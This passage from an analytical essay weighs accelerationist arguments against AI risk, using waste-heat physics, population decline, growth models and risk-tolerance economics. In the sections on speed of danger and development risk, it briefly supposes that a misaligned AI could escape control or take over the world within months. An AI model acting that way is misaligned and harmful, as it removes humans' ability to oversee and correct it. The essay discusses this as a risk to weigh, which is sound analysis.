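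Thiel describes the result as a "really lame world where nothing happens", but allows that such a world may be harder to blow up, a large concession that Andreessen never makes. In 2024 Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should take seriously the power of nuclear weapons and AI to end the world. In a lecture that Arc quotes, he calls stagnation and existential risk "complementary, not contradictory", because fear of existential risk pushes us into stagnation and distracts us from it. This is close to Bostrom's original scheme of two kinds of catastrophe, but adds the claim that fleeing one leads to the other.

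He also wants AI for the sake of growth, even though he dislikes how much of it a few big companies control and expects it to replace workers more than it helps them. He told The Spectator that if society has no other source of growth, we would be "out of our minds not to take it". His own proposals weaken that argument, because if looser rules for medicine and nuclear power brought growth back, the world would have less need to hurry with a technology he counts among the most dangerous.

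In a September 2025 lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to SpaceDaily. Dawn reports that he argued in the same series that people who propose limits on technology threaten to destroy the United States. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes later talks in which Thiel treated stagnation and growing bureaucracy as signs that the modern age is ending. A critic in Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* thinks Thiel now sees stagnation as evidence of a force that uses regulation and the precautionary principle to hold progress back, and no longer as an economic problem.

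Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, covers an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things. Thiel and Wolfe imagine the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who justifies his power by appealing to existential risk, with climate activists and AI safety researchers as his unwitting helpers. Lichtenberg objects that nobody can discuss regulation in good faith on those terms. Lichtenberg's other objection is that the villain looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, but Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong.

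The facts about his two examples count against him, since neither Thunberg nor Yudkowsky wants to stop all science. Thunberg told the United States Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists, and in 2022 she said Germany would be making a mistake if it closed working nuclear plants and turned to coal. Yudkowsky wants to halt the training of powerful AI everywhere, but when he called for this in *Time* in 2023, he suggested an exception for AI systems that work only on biology.

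### Murphy's waste heat

Andreessen wants far more energy as well as more people. He would raise everyone to the level of energy use that rich countries have, then multiply it by 1,000, and he thinks the world could "quite easily" hold 50 billion people or more. (In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith defends technology because it gives people more choice, and if they choose to have fewer children, "then so be it".)

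In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated where steady growth in energy use leads. Almost all the energy we use ends up as heat, whether it runs a car or a computer. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. The amount rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so as a rough estimate

T = 288 × (1 + P / 122,000)^(1/4)

T is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, which is now about 288, or 15 °C. P is the power that people add, in trillions of watts, and 122,000 is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, in the same unit. Murphy assumed growth of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. He noted that American energy use had grown faster than that, on average, since 1650. Starting from today's 20 trillion watts, the formula gives these temperatures:

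| Years from now | Energy use, in trillions of watts | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 15.1 °C |
| 200 | 2,000 | 16.2 °C |
| 300 | 20,000 | 26 °C |
| 400 | 200,000 | 94 °C |

Water would boil a few years after that. The formula leaves out greenhouse gases, including the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the real temperatures would be higher. After 200 years, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which climate scientists expect to raise temperatures by around 3 °C. Sometime in the fourth century of growth, the Earth would become uninhabitable for people.

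Andreessen's target would overheat the Earth even without centuries of compound growth. The average American uses about 9,300 watts. If all 8.3 billion people now alive used 1,000 times that much, the Earth's average temperature would be about 52 °C, and with 50 billion people it would be about 150 °C. He proposes to supply this energy with nuclear fission and fusion, which both add heat that the planet would not otherwise have. Solar panels add much less heat, but they can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight.

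The calculation gives no reason to stop growing now. Waste heat from ten times today's energy use would warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree, so carbon emissions matter far more than waste heat for the next century. Murphy shows only that growth in energy use on Earth has to end within a few centuries, and an accelerationist can accept that in two ways.

One is to move into space, which e/acc's founders want to do anyway. This concedes that energy use on Earth must level off and that further growth has to happen where the heat can escape. It would also delay the limit by only about 1,300 years, because by then growth of 2.3% a year would have humanity using the Sun's entire output. After that, the speed of light limits growth. Even a civilization spreading outwards at that speed would be adding volume at less than 2.3% a year after 130 years, because the volume grows only with the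 cube of the time. Murphy doubts that we will get even that far. The *Podcast Appearances* page of his blog, Do the Math, lists an April 2026 interview about why space ambitions are "pure delusion". He may be too pessimistic about that, but his arithmetic doesn't depend on it. If an end to growth in energy use is a catastrophe, as the founders' measure implies, then a catastrophe is certain and we can only affect when it happens.

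The other reply is that the economy can grow without using more energy. The American economy has grown by about 60% since 2000 while using roughly the same amount. Murphy argues that this can't go on forever. If output grew by 2% a year for 400 years while energy use and its price stayed the same, the economy would be about 2,750 times as large. Energy's share of spending would fall from around 8% to 0.003%, and one rich person could buy the whole supply. An economist would answer that the price would rise as soon as somebody tried, and that many essential things, such as water, are cheap.

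Efficiency gains will contribute little to growth over such a long time. The best LED lamps already turn about half of their electricity into light, so they can't become much more than twice as efficient. Nearly all the growth would have to come from things like better medicine, software and music. That seems possible for a very long time, and physics doesn't obviously rule it out.

This reply doesn't help e/acc's founders, who measure progress by energy, but Andreessen can use it, and he quotes the designer Buckminster Fuller on learning to "do everything with nothing". If he does, he doesn't need 1,000 times as much energy, and people could go on prospering after their energy use levelled off. He would still disagree with Hickel about how high that level should be and whether rich countries have already passed it.

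## Population decline described as a greater danger than misaligned AI

Andreessen counts people among the sources of growth and warns that rich countries are running short of them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has repeatedly called falling birth rates the greatest danger to civilization, and in 2022 he ranked them above AI. If he is right, governments that slow AI down are guarding against the lesser danger, and they may also be delaying machines that could make up for the shortage of workers.

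Musk shares the e/acc founders' goal of a growing population, though he is not one of them. He fears population collapse, a long, steep fall in human numbers caused by birth rates below replacement. In 2002, Bostrom saw little danger in such a decline.

### What Musk has said since 2017

Musk wrote on Twitter on 6 July 2017, "The world's population is accelerating towards collapse, but few seem to notice or care." According to Fortune (2017), he was responding to a New Scientist article reporting that women in half of the world's countries have too few children to replace their parents' generation. He did not compare the danger with any other.

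In August 2019, during a debate in Shanghai with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, Elon Musk called population collapse the biggest problem the world will face in 20 years. The transcript published by Caixin Global (2019) shows that he began with the condition "Assuming AI is fine, assuming there's a benevolent AI", so his ranking left out the danger from misaligned AI. Less than two weeks later, DW's *Population decline will hit China hard* (2019) quoted the rest of the remark without that condition.

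Musk soon dropped the condition too. The Hill reported that on 27 July 2021 he called population collapse "potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization". In December he called it "one of the biggest risks to civilization", according to Fortune (2021). In a 2022 interview covered by JOE, he named the falling birth rate, AI going wrong and religious extremism as the main threats to humanity, and thought the birth rate might be the biggest.

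Elon Musk ranked low birth rates above AI as a risk in June 2022. "It's a bigger risk than AI, so I'd put it at #1," he tweeted, as quoted in Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022). He added that humanity would cease to exist if the trends continued. On 7 July he called a collapsing birth rate "the biggest danger civilization faces by far", in a tweet that Teslarati (2022) reproduced. In late August he called it "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", though Fortune (2022) noted his qualification that he also considers warming a major risk.

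Musk has continued to warn about population decline since then, mostly without ranking it against other dangers. He told Fox News in 2025 that "civilization will disappear" unless birth rates change, according to NewsNation's *Musk says ‘civilization will disappear’ unless birth rates change*. In August 2026 he responded to a post about Singapore, where women now have 0.87 children on average, with "Humans are disappearing", according to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026). On 26 October he said that many cultures were dying out, according to Infox.ru's *Илон Маск заявил о риске исчезновения культур из-за снижения рождаемости* (2026), which gives his words in Russian. The loss of a culture is a different danger from the loss of humanity, because a culture can vanish while humanity as a whole does well.

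Musk's 2022 ranking is hard to reconcile with his October 2024 estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). To rank population collapse higher, he would have to think low birth rates are even more likely to do comparable harm. His 2019 version avoids this problem because it compares population collapse only with the dangers that remain if AI turns out well. But a benevolent AI could do much of the work that the missing people would have done, so population decline would matter least in the case where he ranks it first.

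Few other prominent advocates of higher birth rates say whether population decline or misaligned AI is the greater danger. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde does not rank them. "Only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning," he said in a lecture quoted in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, comes closer to Musk's view. He expects innovation to nearly stop for a long time once the world's population and economy shrink, and worries that this will happen before anyone builds AI that can do everything people do.

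### How far the population could fall

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates. The replacement rate, at which each generation replaces itself, is about 2.1 in rich countries. Worldwide it is nearer 2.2, because more children in poor countries die before they grow up. The world's fertility rate was about 5 in 1950. It was 3.3 in 1990 and is 2.3 now, according to UN figures reported by IISD, a sustainable development research institute. About two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement.

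The population keeps growing for decades after the birth rate falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It also estimates that the 2100 population would be more than 14 billion if women had half a child more on average than it expects, or about 7 billion if they had half a child fewer.

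Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think even the UN's central projection is too high. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they estimate that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN does. In 37 countries with recent data, they counted about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. They also split the fall in birth rates across 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a shared trend and local ones. The local trend is downward in 219 places, and none has levelled off.

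Fertility is falling fastest in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, whom earlier projections had relied on to keep the average up. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because women have children in whole numbers, small changes in what people want can move the average a lot. If every second woman has one child fewer, a fertility rate of 1.8 drops to 1.3.

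### Jones's empty planet

Musk gives little explanation of why fewer people would be a catastrophe. In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones offers an explanation that fits the accelerationists' fear of stagnation. Everybody can use the same idea at once, so living standards depend on how many ideas exist. New ideas come from people, so a shrinking population finds fewer each year.

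In his simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Call today's growth rate g, and suppose the population shrinks at a steady rate η. The growth rate of knowledge then shrinks at the same pace, and after t years it is g × e^(−ηt). Adding up all the growth from now until the end of time gives g/η, so knowledge levels off at

A* = A₀ × e^(g/η)

where A₀ is today's stock of knowledge. If knowledge grows by 1% a year now and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, g/η is 2, and knowledge ends up at e², about 7.4 times today's level. It is as if the world had 200 more years of growth at the present pace, spread over all of future time.

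The simple model assumes that ideas stay as easy to find as they are now. Jones and three colleagues had earlier studied farming, medicine and computer chips, and found that it takes more and more researchers to keep progress going at the same pace. Allowing for this, income per person levels off at

y* = y₀ × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

Here y₀ is today's income, λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, and γ measures how much a larger population raises income in the long run. The case studies put γ at about a third. The table applies both formulas with g at 1%, and its birth rates assume 30 years between generations.

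| Births per woman | Yearly fall in population | Final income if ideas stay as easy to find | Final income if they keep getting harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 7.4 times today's | 1.9 to 2.5 times |
| 1.6 | 1% | 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| 1.3 | 1.5% | 1.9 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

Nobody in these futures becomes poorer than people are today. But the futures would probably still meet Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation, because doubling today's income is unlikely to bring humanity near technological maturity, and the population would keep shrinking until nobody was left.

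The result depends on the population shrinking forever. If it fell to two billion and stayed there, people would keep having new ideas. Living standards would then rise without limit in both versions of the model, though ever more slowly if ideas kept getting harder to find. The model also treats everyone as a researcher, when only about one person in a thousand works as one. Raising that share to four in a thousand would make up for losing three-quarters of the population.

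Jones also finds that a government can wait too long to reverse population decline. Parents have fewer children than would be best for everyone because they don't take into account the ideas their children might contribute to the rest of the world. A government could correct this by encouraging births. But once the population is very small compared with the existing stock of knowledge, an extra person's ideas add so little that even an ideal government would let the decline continue. That is a reason to act early on birth rates, though reaching that point takes generations.

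### Stabilizing the population

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, of the University of Texas at Austin, make a broader case in *After the Spike* (2025). The title refers to how the human population would look on a graph covering thousands of years, rising from one billion around 1800 to perhaps ten billion and then falling almost as fast. They argue that large populations make life better for each member, partly through new ideas and partly because people share fixed costs. Developing a vaccine costs about the same whether a million people need it or a billion, so a small world may never develop one for a rare disease.

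They also think it is good for more people to have good lives, which is close to the premise behind Verdon's duty to future humans. But they reject pressuring women to have children, and they want the population to stabilize, while e/acc's founders want it to keep growing.

Spears and Geruso also argue that lower birth rates would do little to help the climate, because even a steep drop barely changes the population over the next few decades, when countries need to cut emissions. Kimberly Nicholas, a sustainability scientist quoted by Fortune, makes the same point about timing. If population change is too slow to help the climate, it is also too slow to be an emergency on the same timescale, which weakens Musk's comparison with global warming.

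They are pessimistic about a recovery. In countries with good records, women's average number of children over a lifetime has never returned to replacement after falling below about 1.9. Their article *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* explains that they use lifetime averages because the yearly rate can mislead, falling when women postpone having children and rising again when the postponing slows.

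### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Musk and others in his August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. He called the idea that low birth rates could drive humans extinct "100% false", and thought the world's population would take centuries to fall below its current level, if it ever did. He cited projections that by 2100 Germany would shrink from 80 million people to 70 million, Japan from 125 million to 70 million, and China from 1.4 billion to 800 million. He pointed out that Americans and Europeans in the early 1900s were terrified of how many Chinese people there were, when there were about 500 million.

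The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Is An Idiot*, whose author wrote a book on low fertility, also argues that population decline is too gradual to be called a "collapse."

Alexander's timetable now looks too slow. If the population peaks at 9 billion around 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, it could fall below today's level before 2100. Even so, most people alive early in that decline would see a world about as crowded as ours.

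His "100% false" is also too strong arithmetically. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) assumes that the world settles at 1.35 births per woman, and projects about two billion people in 2200, one billion in 2300, ten million in 2500 and fewer than 10,000 by 3000. The middle of this timetable does not fit a constant birth rate, because the population halves in one century and then falls a hundredfold in the next two. But the end date is about right, because at 1.35 births per woman the population shrinks by roughly 1.5% a year, which would take it from two billion to 10,000 in about 830 years.

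For low birth rates to end humanity, every group on Earth would have to keep having too few children for about 30 generations. Alexander notes that the Amish have around seven children per family, and that if current trends continued, they would equal the rest of the American population in number around 2250. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community as a similar case. These groups' birth rates may fall, and some of their children may leave. But only one group has to stay above replacement for humanity to survive, and that group's share of the population grows with each generation. Most people might then dislike much of what accelerationists want, but Musk's warning that humanity will cease to exist would be wrong.

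Alexander also thinks that losing researchers matters less than it seems. He roughly estimates that science slows about tenfold each century if the number of researchers stays the same, because people make the easy discoveries first. Research in 2100 would then run at 10% of today's pace, and losing 30% of the researchers would lower that to 7%. This weakens the accelerationists' case for having more children, because the number of researchers would have to grow tenfold every century to keep science at today's speed. Even Andreessen's 50 billion people would not be enough for long, so anyone who wants growth to continue has to rely on something other than births.

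### When machines do the research

Alexander's main reason for not worrying was AI. In 2022 he put the chance of reaching 2100 without either transformative AI or genetic engineering for intelligence at 5% to 10%. Jones had also considered AI that could "augment or even replace people as researchers", according to a summary of his work quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. The summary also mentions finding talented people whom poverty or discrimination had kept out of science. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick predict very low birth rates for the foreseeable future but add that AI could change all of this.

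In Jones's simplest model, growth falls to zero as the population dwindles. If the model also included AI systems that produced new ideas at a tenth of the rate of today's population and never improved, growth would instead fall from 1% a year to 0.1%, and income would keep doubling about every 700 years, without limit. Growth would speed up if the AI systems improved or multiplied. A population shrinking by 0.5% a year would take about 139 years to halve, so even slow progress in AI could make up for the loss.

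By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it was doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. But research done on a computer is the easiest kind to automate. Testing a new drug still takes patients, doctors and years of observation, and if machines did 90% of the work in medicine, the 10% that still needed people could limit how fast medicine advances. So the share of research that AI does matters less than whether the rest can continue with fewer people. Robots and better simulations might eventually remove that limit, but nobody has shown how soon.

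AI also weakens the economic worries. A shrinking population has fewer workers to support each retired person. Alexander finds it odd to fear both this labour shortage and mass unemployment from automation, since machines that can replace workers would also relieve a shortage. People can reasonably fear the two at different times, such as a shortage of nurses this decade and a surplus of office workers in the next, but AI good enough to put most people out of work would leave little reason to fear a shortage.

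AI cannot replace the lives of people who are never born. If Spears and Geruso are right that a good life is worth having for its own sake, a world of 100 million people served by highly capable machines has lost something, however rich it is. E/acc's founders have less reason than Musk to be troubled by this loss, since much of what they have said implies that conscious machines could replace the missing people.

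### Speed, reversibility and likelihood

Population declines slowly, even when birth rates fall very fast. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026) models a simple world in which everyone lives to 79 and has children at 25. For one generation, couples have one child instead of two, and then they return to two. The population eventually halves permanently, but the fall takes about 80 years, and at first only the youngest age groups are smaller. The number of working-age people for each older person stays at 3.3 for the first 15 years and reaches its lowest point, half that, about 65 years after the change.

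Misaligned AI could cause harm far more quickly than population decline. An AI system might take control of the world within years or even months of gaining the ability, and the people who fear this expect it in the next few decades. Governments would have little time to learn from early mistakes. They have had plenty of warning about population decline. Japan's birth rate fell below replacement in the 1970s, and demographers have studied the consequences ever since.

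Population decline is slow, but on recent evidence it is harder to reverse than Alexander assumed. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories whose fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. Singapore has set aside close to S$7 billion (about US$5.5 billion) for marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but its birth rate is at a record low.

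Still, a society that fails to raise its birth rate can try again in the next generation, while people who lose control to a hostile AI, or are killed by it, cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 10% chance in each generation of returning to replacement fertility and staying there. The chance that it fails to do so over 33 generations, roughly a thousand years, is about 3%.

The dangers also differ in likelihood. Some fall in population is very probable, and the UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%. Extinction from low birth rates is very improbable, since it would take centuries in which no group's birth rate recovered and no technology altered the trend. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from almost nothing to near certainty, and Musk's own is 10% to 20%. Weighing the near-certainty of a smaller population against the possibility of an AI catastrophe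 means comparing a mild outcome with an extreme one. Between the two extinction risks, AI is the greater unless its risk is far below Musk's estimate.

Population decline could still justify hurrying if the world had to build AI before it ran out of researchers, but the number of potential researchers would fall little during a ten-year delay. Even by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate, the world's population will keep growing for another 30 years. The number of potential researchers may start to fall sooner, because China does a large part of the world's research and its population is already shrinking. But a country whose population fell by 0.5% a year would lose only about 5% of its people in ten years.

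## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk of extinction

Accelerationists also argue that a growing civilization is less likely to die out than a stagnant one. If they are right, even someone who cares only about survival should want faster growth.

On Manifold, Hsu asked Verdon what would happen if the people who fear AI got their way. Verdon compared an Earth where a world government controls a single powerful AI and holds technology back with an Earth that keeps accelerating and settles Mars. In his scenario, the solar system then drifts back through the plane of the galaxy, where he says there are more asteroids. The accelerated Earth has the technology to protect itself, but an impact wipes out the people on the stagnant Earth, who have perhaps convinced themselves that asteroids are not a problem.

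### Asteroids and other natural dangers

The Sun crosses the galactic plane about once every 30 million years, and it last did so within the past few million. Some astronomers suspect that each crossing dislodges comets from the outer solar system, though the ages of known craters give this only weak support. If this is the danger Verdon has in mind, it is about 30 million years away.

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is small over the next few centuries. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this risk from how long humans have lasted, which is at least 200,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, our chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 1.6 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given us a 10% chance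 of surviving, so the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 too. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, the paper estimates that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

Asteroids account for only part of the natural risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from misaligned AI. The table shows how many years of natural risk, at 1 in 870,000 a year, would equal each of several estimates of the risk from AI. The superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions who took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

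| Estimate of the risk from AI | Probability | Years of natural danger that add up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3,300 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 3% | 26,000 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 92,000 |
| Musk in 2024, upper figure | 20% | 194,000 |

These estimates all date from 2024 or earlier and may be out of date, because AI has advanced very fast since then. But even the lowest implies that a stagnant civilization would survive natural dangers for thousands of years. A fifty-year pause would expose humanity to a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 17,000. It wouldn't remove the risk from AI, but it would make up for the added natural risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

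A civilization whose technology stayed at today's level would not be helpless against asteroids. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids wider than 10 kilometres that come near the Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Verdon's stagnant Earth dies from a failure of government more than of technology, because its rulers ignore a danger they could have prepared for.

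Better technology for moving asteroids could also raise the risk of an impact. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one towards it. Because natural impacts are so rare, they thought misuse might be the greater danger.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Human-made dangers give accelerationists a much stronger argument. If growth stopped tomorrow, nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to engineer a virus would still exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains the best-known model of this argument. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI-focused investment firm.

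They start with the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, δ, and assume that it depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the danger over all of time gives a total X, and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X). Since technology passes through each level once, they can add up the danger level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. It is in the denominator, so going faster through any stretch of technology, however dangerous, lowers the danger from that stretch.

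Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% for the next century of progress, 0.2% for the century after that, and zero from then on. The yearly risks add up to 0.3, which gives humanity about a 74% chance of surviving. If progress runs twice as fast, the total falls to 0.15 and the chance of surviving rises to about 86%, although the yearly risk doubles after 50 years instead of 100. If progress stops while the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%, and the chance of lasting five thousand is under 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to reversing progress. The yearly risk may have been much lower in 1924, but a world returned to that level of technology would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

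The model offers no reason to expect the safe period at the end. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So they add a government, or "planner", that can give up some consumption for safety. It chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and the danger becomes

δ = d × A^α × x^β

where d is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much sacrifice reduces it. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology doubles the danger and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubles can therefore keep its old standard of living, spend everything extra on safety, and halve its danger.

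Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and extra consumption matters less and less compared with staying alive. In one economic model, humanity has some chance of surviving for good only if γ is above 1. In that case, the risk rises while people are poor enough to prefer consumption to safety, and falls once they are rich enough to pay for safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some forms of pollution have followed it.

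Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ at 1.5, technology growing at 2% a year, and a current risk of about 0.1% a year. The simulated risk peaks at a little under 0.2% a year around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology skips ten years of risk, totaling about 1.1%, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

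That modest gain would disappear if the leap itself carried a one-off risk of about 1.1%. Someone who thinks ten more years of safety research would lower the risk from AI by two percentage points should prefer the ten years, even if the rest of the simulation is right.

### When speed adds to the danger

The argument depends on every technology speeding up together, including those that protect us. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective policies and tools improve over time at a rate nobody can raise. Humanity can survive if technology grows slowly enough, but catastrophe becomes certain if technology outruns the protection. People who worry about AI think we are in a similar situation, because AI systems are improving faster than the methods for controlling them.

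Danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from living with it afterwards. An AI that might escape control is probably most dangerous when somebody first builds and deploys it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, because people check less carefully or have no time to learn from mistakes, the total risk doubles. If only development is dangerous, stopping it altogether is the safest option.

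Both kinds of danger probably exist, so the safest speed may be somewhere in between. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction a year at any speed, while new development adds a risk that is 0.4% a year at today's pace and rises with the square of the pace. The table covers the amount of progress that now takes ten years.

| Pace | Years needed | Danger per year | Total danger |
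|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 5 | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Today's | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Half | 20 | 0.2% | 4% |
| A tenth | 100 | 0.104% | 10.4% |

With these invented numbers, half speed is safest. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate may still be lower than the current one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took the newer version as proof that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely, and advised executives to accelerate through uncertainty. But according to one of the passages it quotes, faster growth can raise the danger from new experiments. The long-run danger of zero growth is not an argument against slower growth.

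Another weak point is the assumption about safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a government that responds well to danger can make acceleration safer even when much of the risk comes from development. But that result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. They call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of risk from development.

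Governments may not behave like the planner, either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version, a commenter objected that fear of conquest drives countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. This seems right at least about arms races, since the United States was the richest country in the world when it built most of its nuclear arsenal. AI companies and the governments behind them are also in a race, and getting richer will not end it by itself.

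A high risk of extinction may weaken the incentive to prevent any single catastrophe, even though safety spending matters most in dangerous times. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) treats the risk of extinction as a form of discounting, because a future that may never arrive counts for less. If the world faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, and removing a separate one-off risk of 1% adds about ten years on average. If the yearly risk is 1%, the world can expect to last only about 100 years, and removing the same one-off risk adds about one.

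Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the case for speeding through the period of peak danger might fail if danger is still low and the peak is very high. In the simple model, the peak's height makes no difference, since humanity has to cross it to reach safety. But a world with a danger of 1 in 10,000 a year can expect to last 10,000 years if the danger stays at that level, and it could spend a few centuries looking for a safer way across.

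Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation* claims that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", which is stronger than the model supports. In a more careful 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers the danger partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that their paper doesn't support Andreessen's manifesto if the manifesto means that society should never give up much consumption for safety. Accelerationists who oppose all such regulation therefore can't rely on the part of the model that explains why the future becomes safe.

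### How much risk growth is worth

Jones, whose model of a shrinking population worries accelerationists, assumes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI brings both growth and danger, and asks how much danger people should accept.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it runs. Jones compares the value of the extra growth with the value of a year of life. Americans' choices about risk suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them and an extra dollar less valuable. In Jones's model, society should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk.

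At γ = 1, reaching that ratio takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. At γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance that everybody dies is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio to reach is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should never turn the AI on. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures, and they illustrate how sharply the answer can change within the range of what experts believe.

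He also worked out the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. The table gives his results for AI that brings 10% growth and for AI that immediately brings unlimited consumption, with and without a halving of the death rate. Halving it would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
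|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth adds little, because on Jones's figures an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that any amount of consumption could provide. Longer lives change the answer because their value isn't capped in this way. Living for another century is good in the same way as avoiding death in a catastrophe.

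Accelerationists have a better case when they promise cures than when they promise riches. They also can't easily combine the large risks that Jones sometimes finds acceptable with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve, in which risk eventually falls as societies grow richer. Rich societies spend on safety in that model because γ is above 1, but at γ = 2 or 3 Jones finds that people should accept only small risks for the sake of growth alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the danger grows with output. When γ is above 1, its planner tolerates very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow.

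Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, since humanity survives in the second case. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. His figure of about $10 million for an American life implies that removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. He has since written a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk (cited in Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*).

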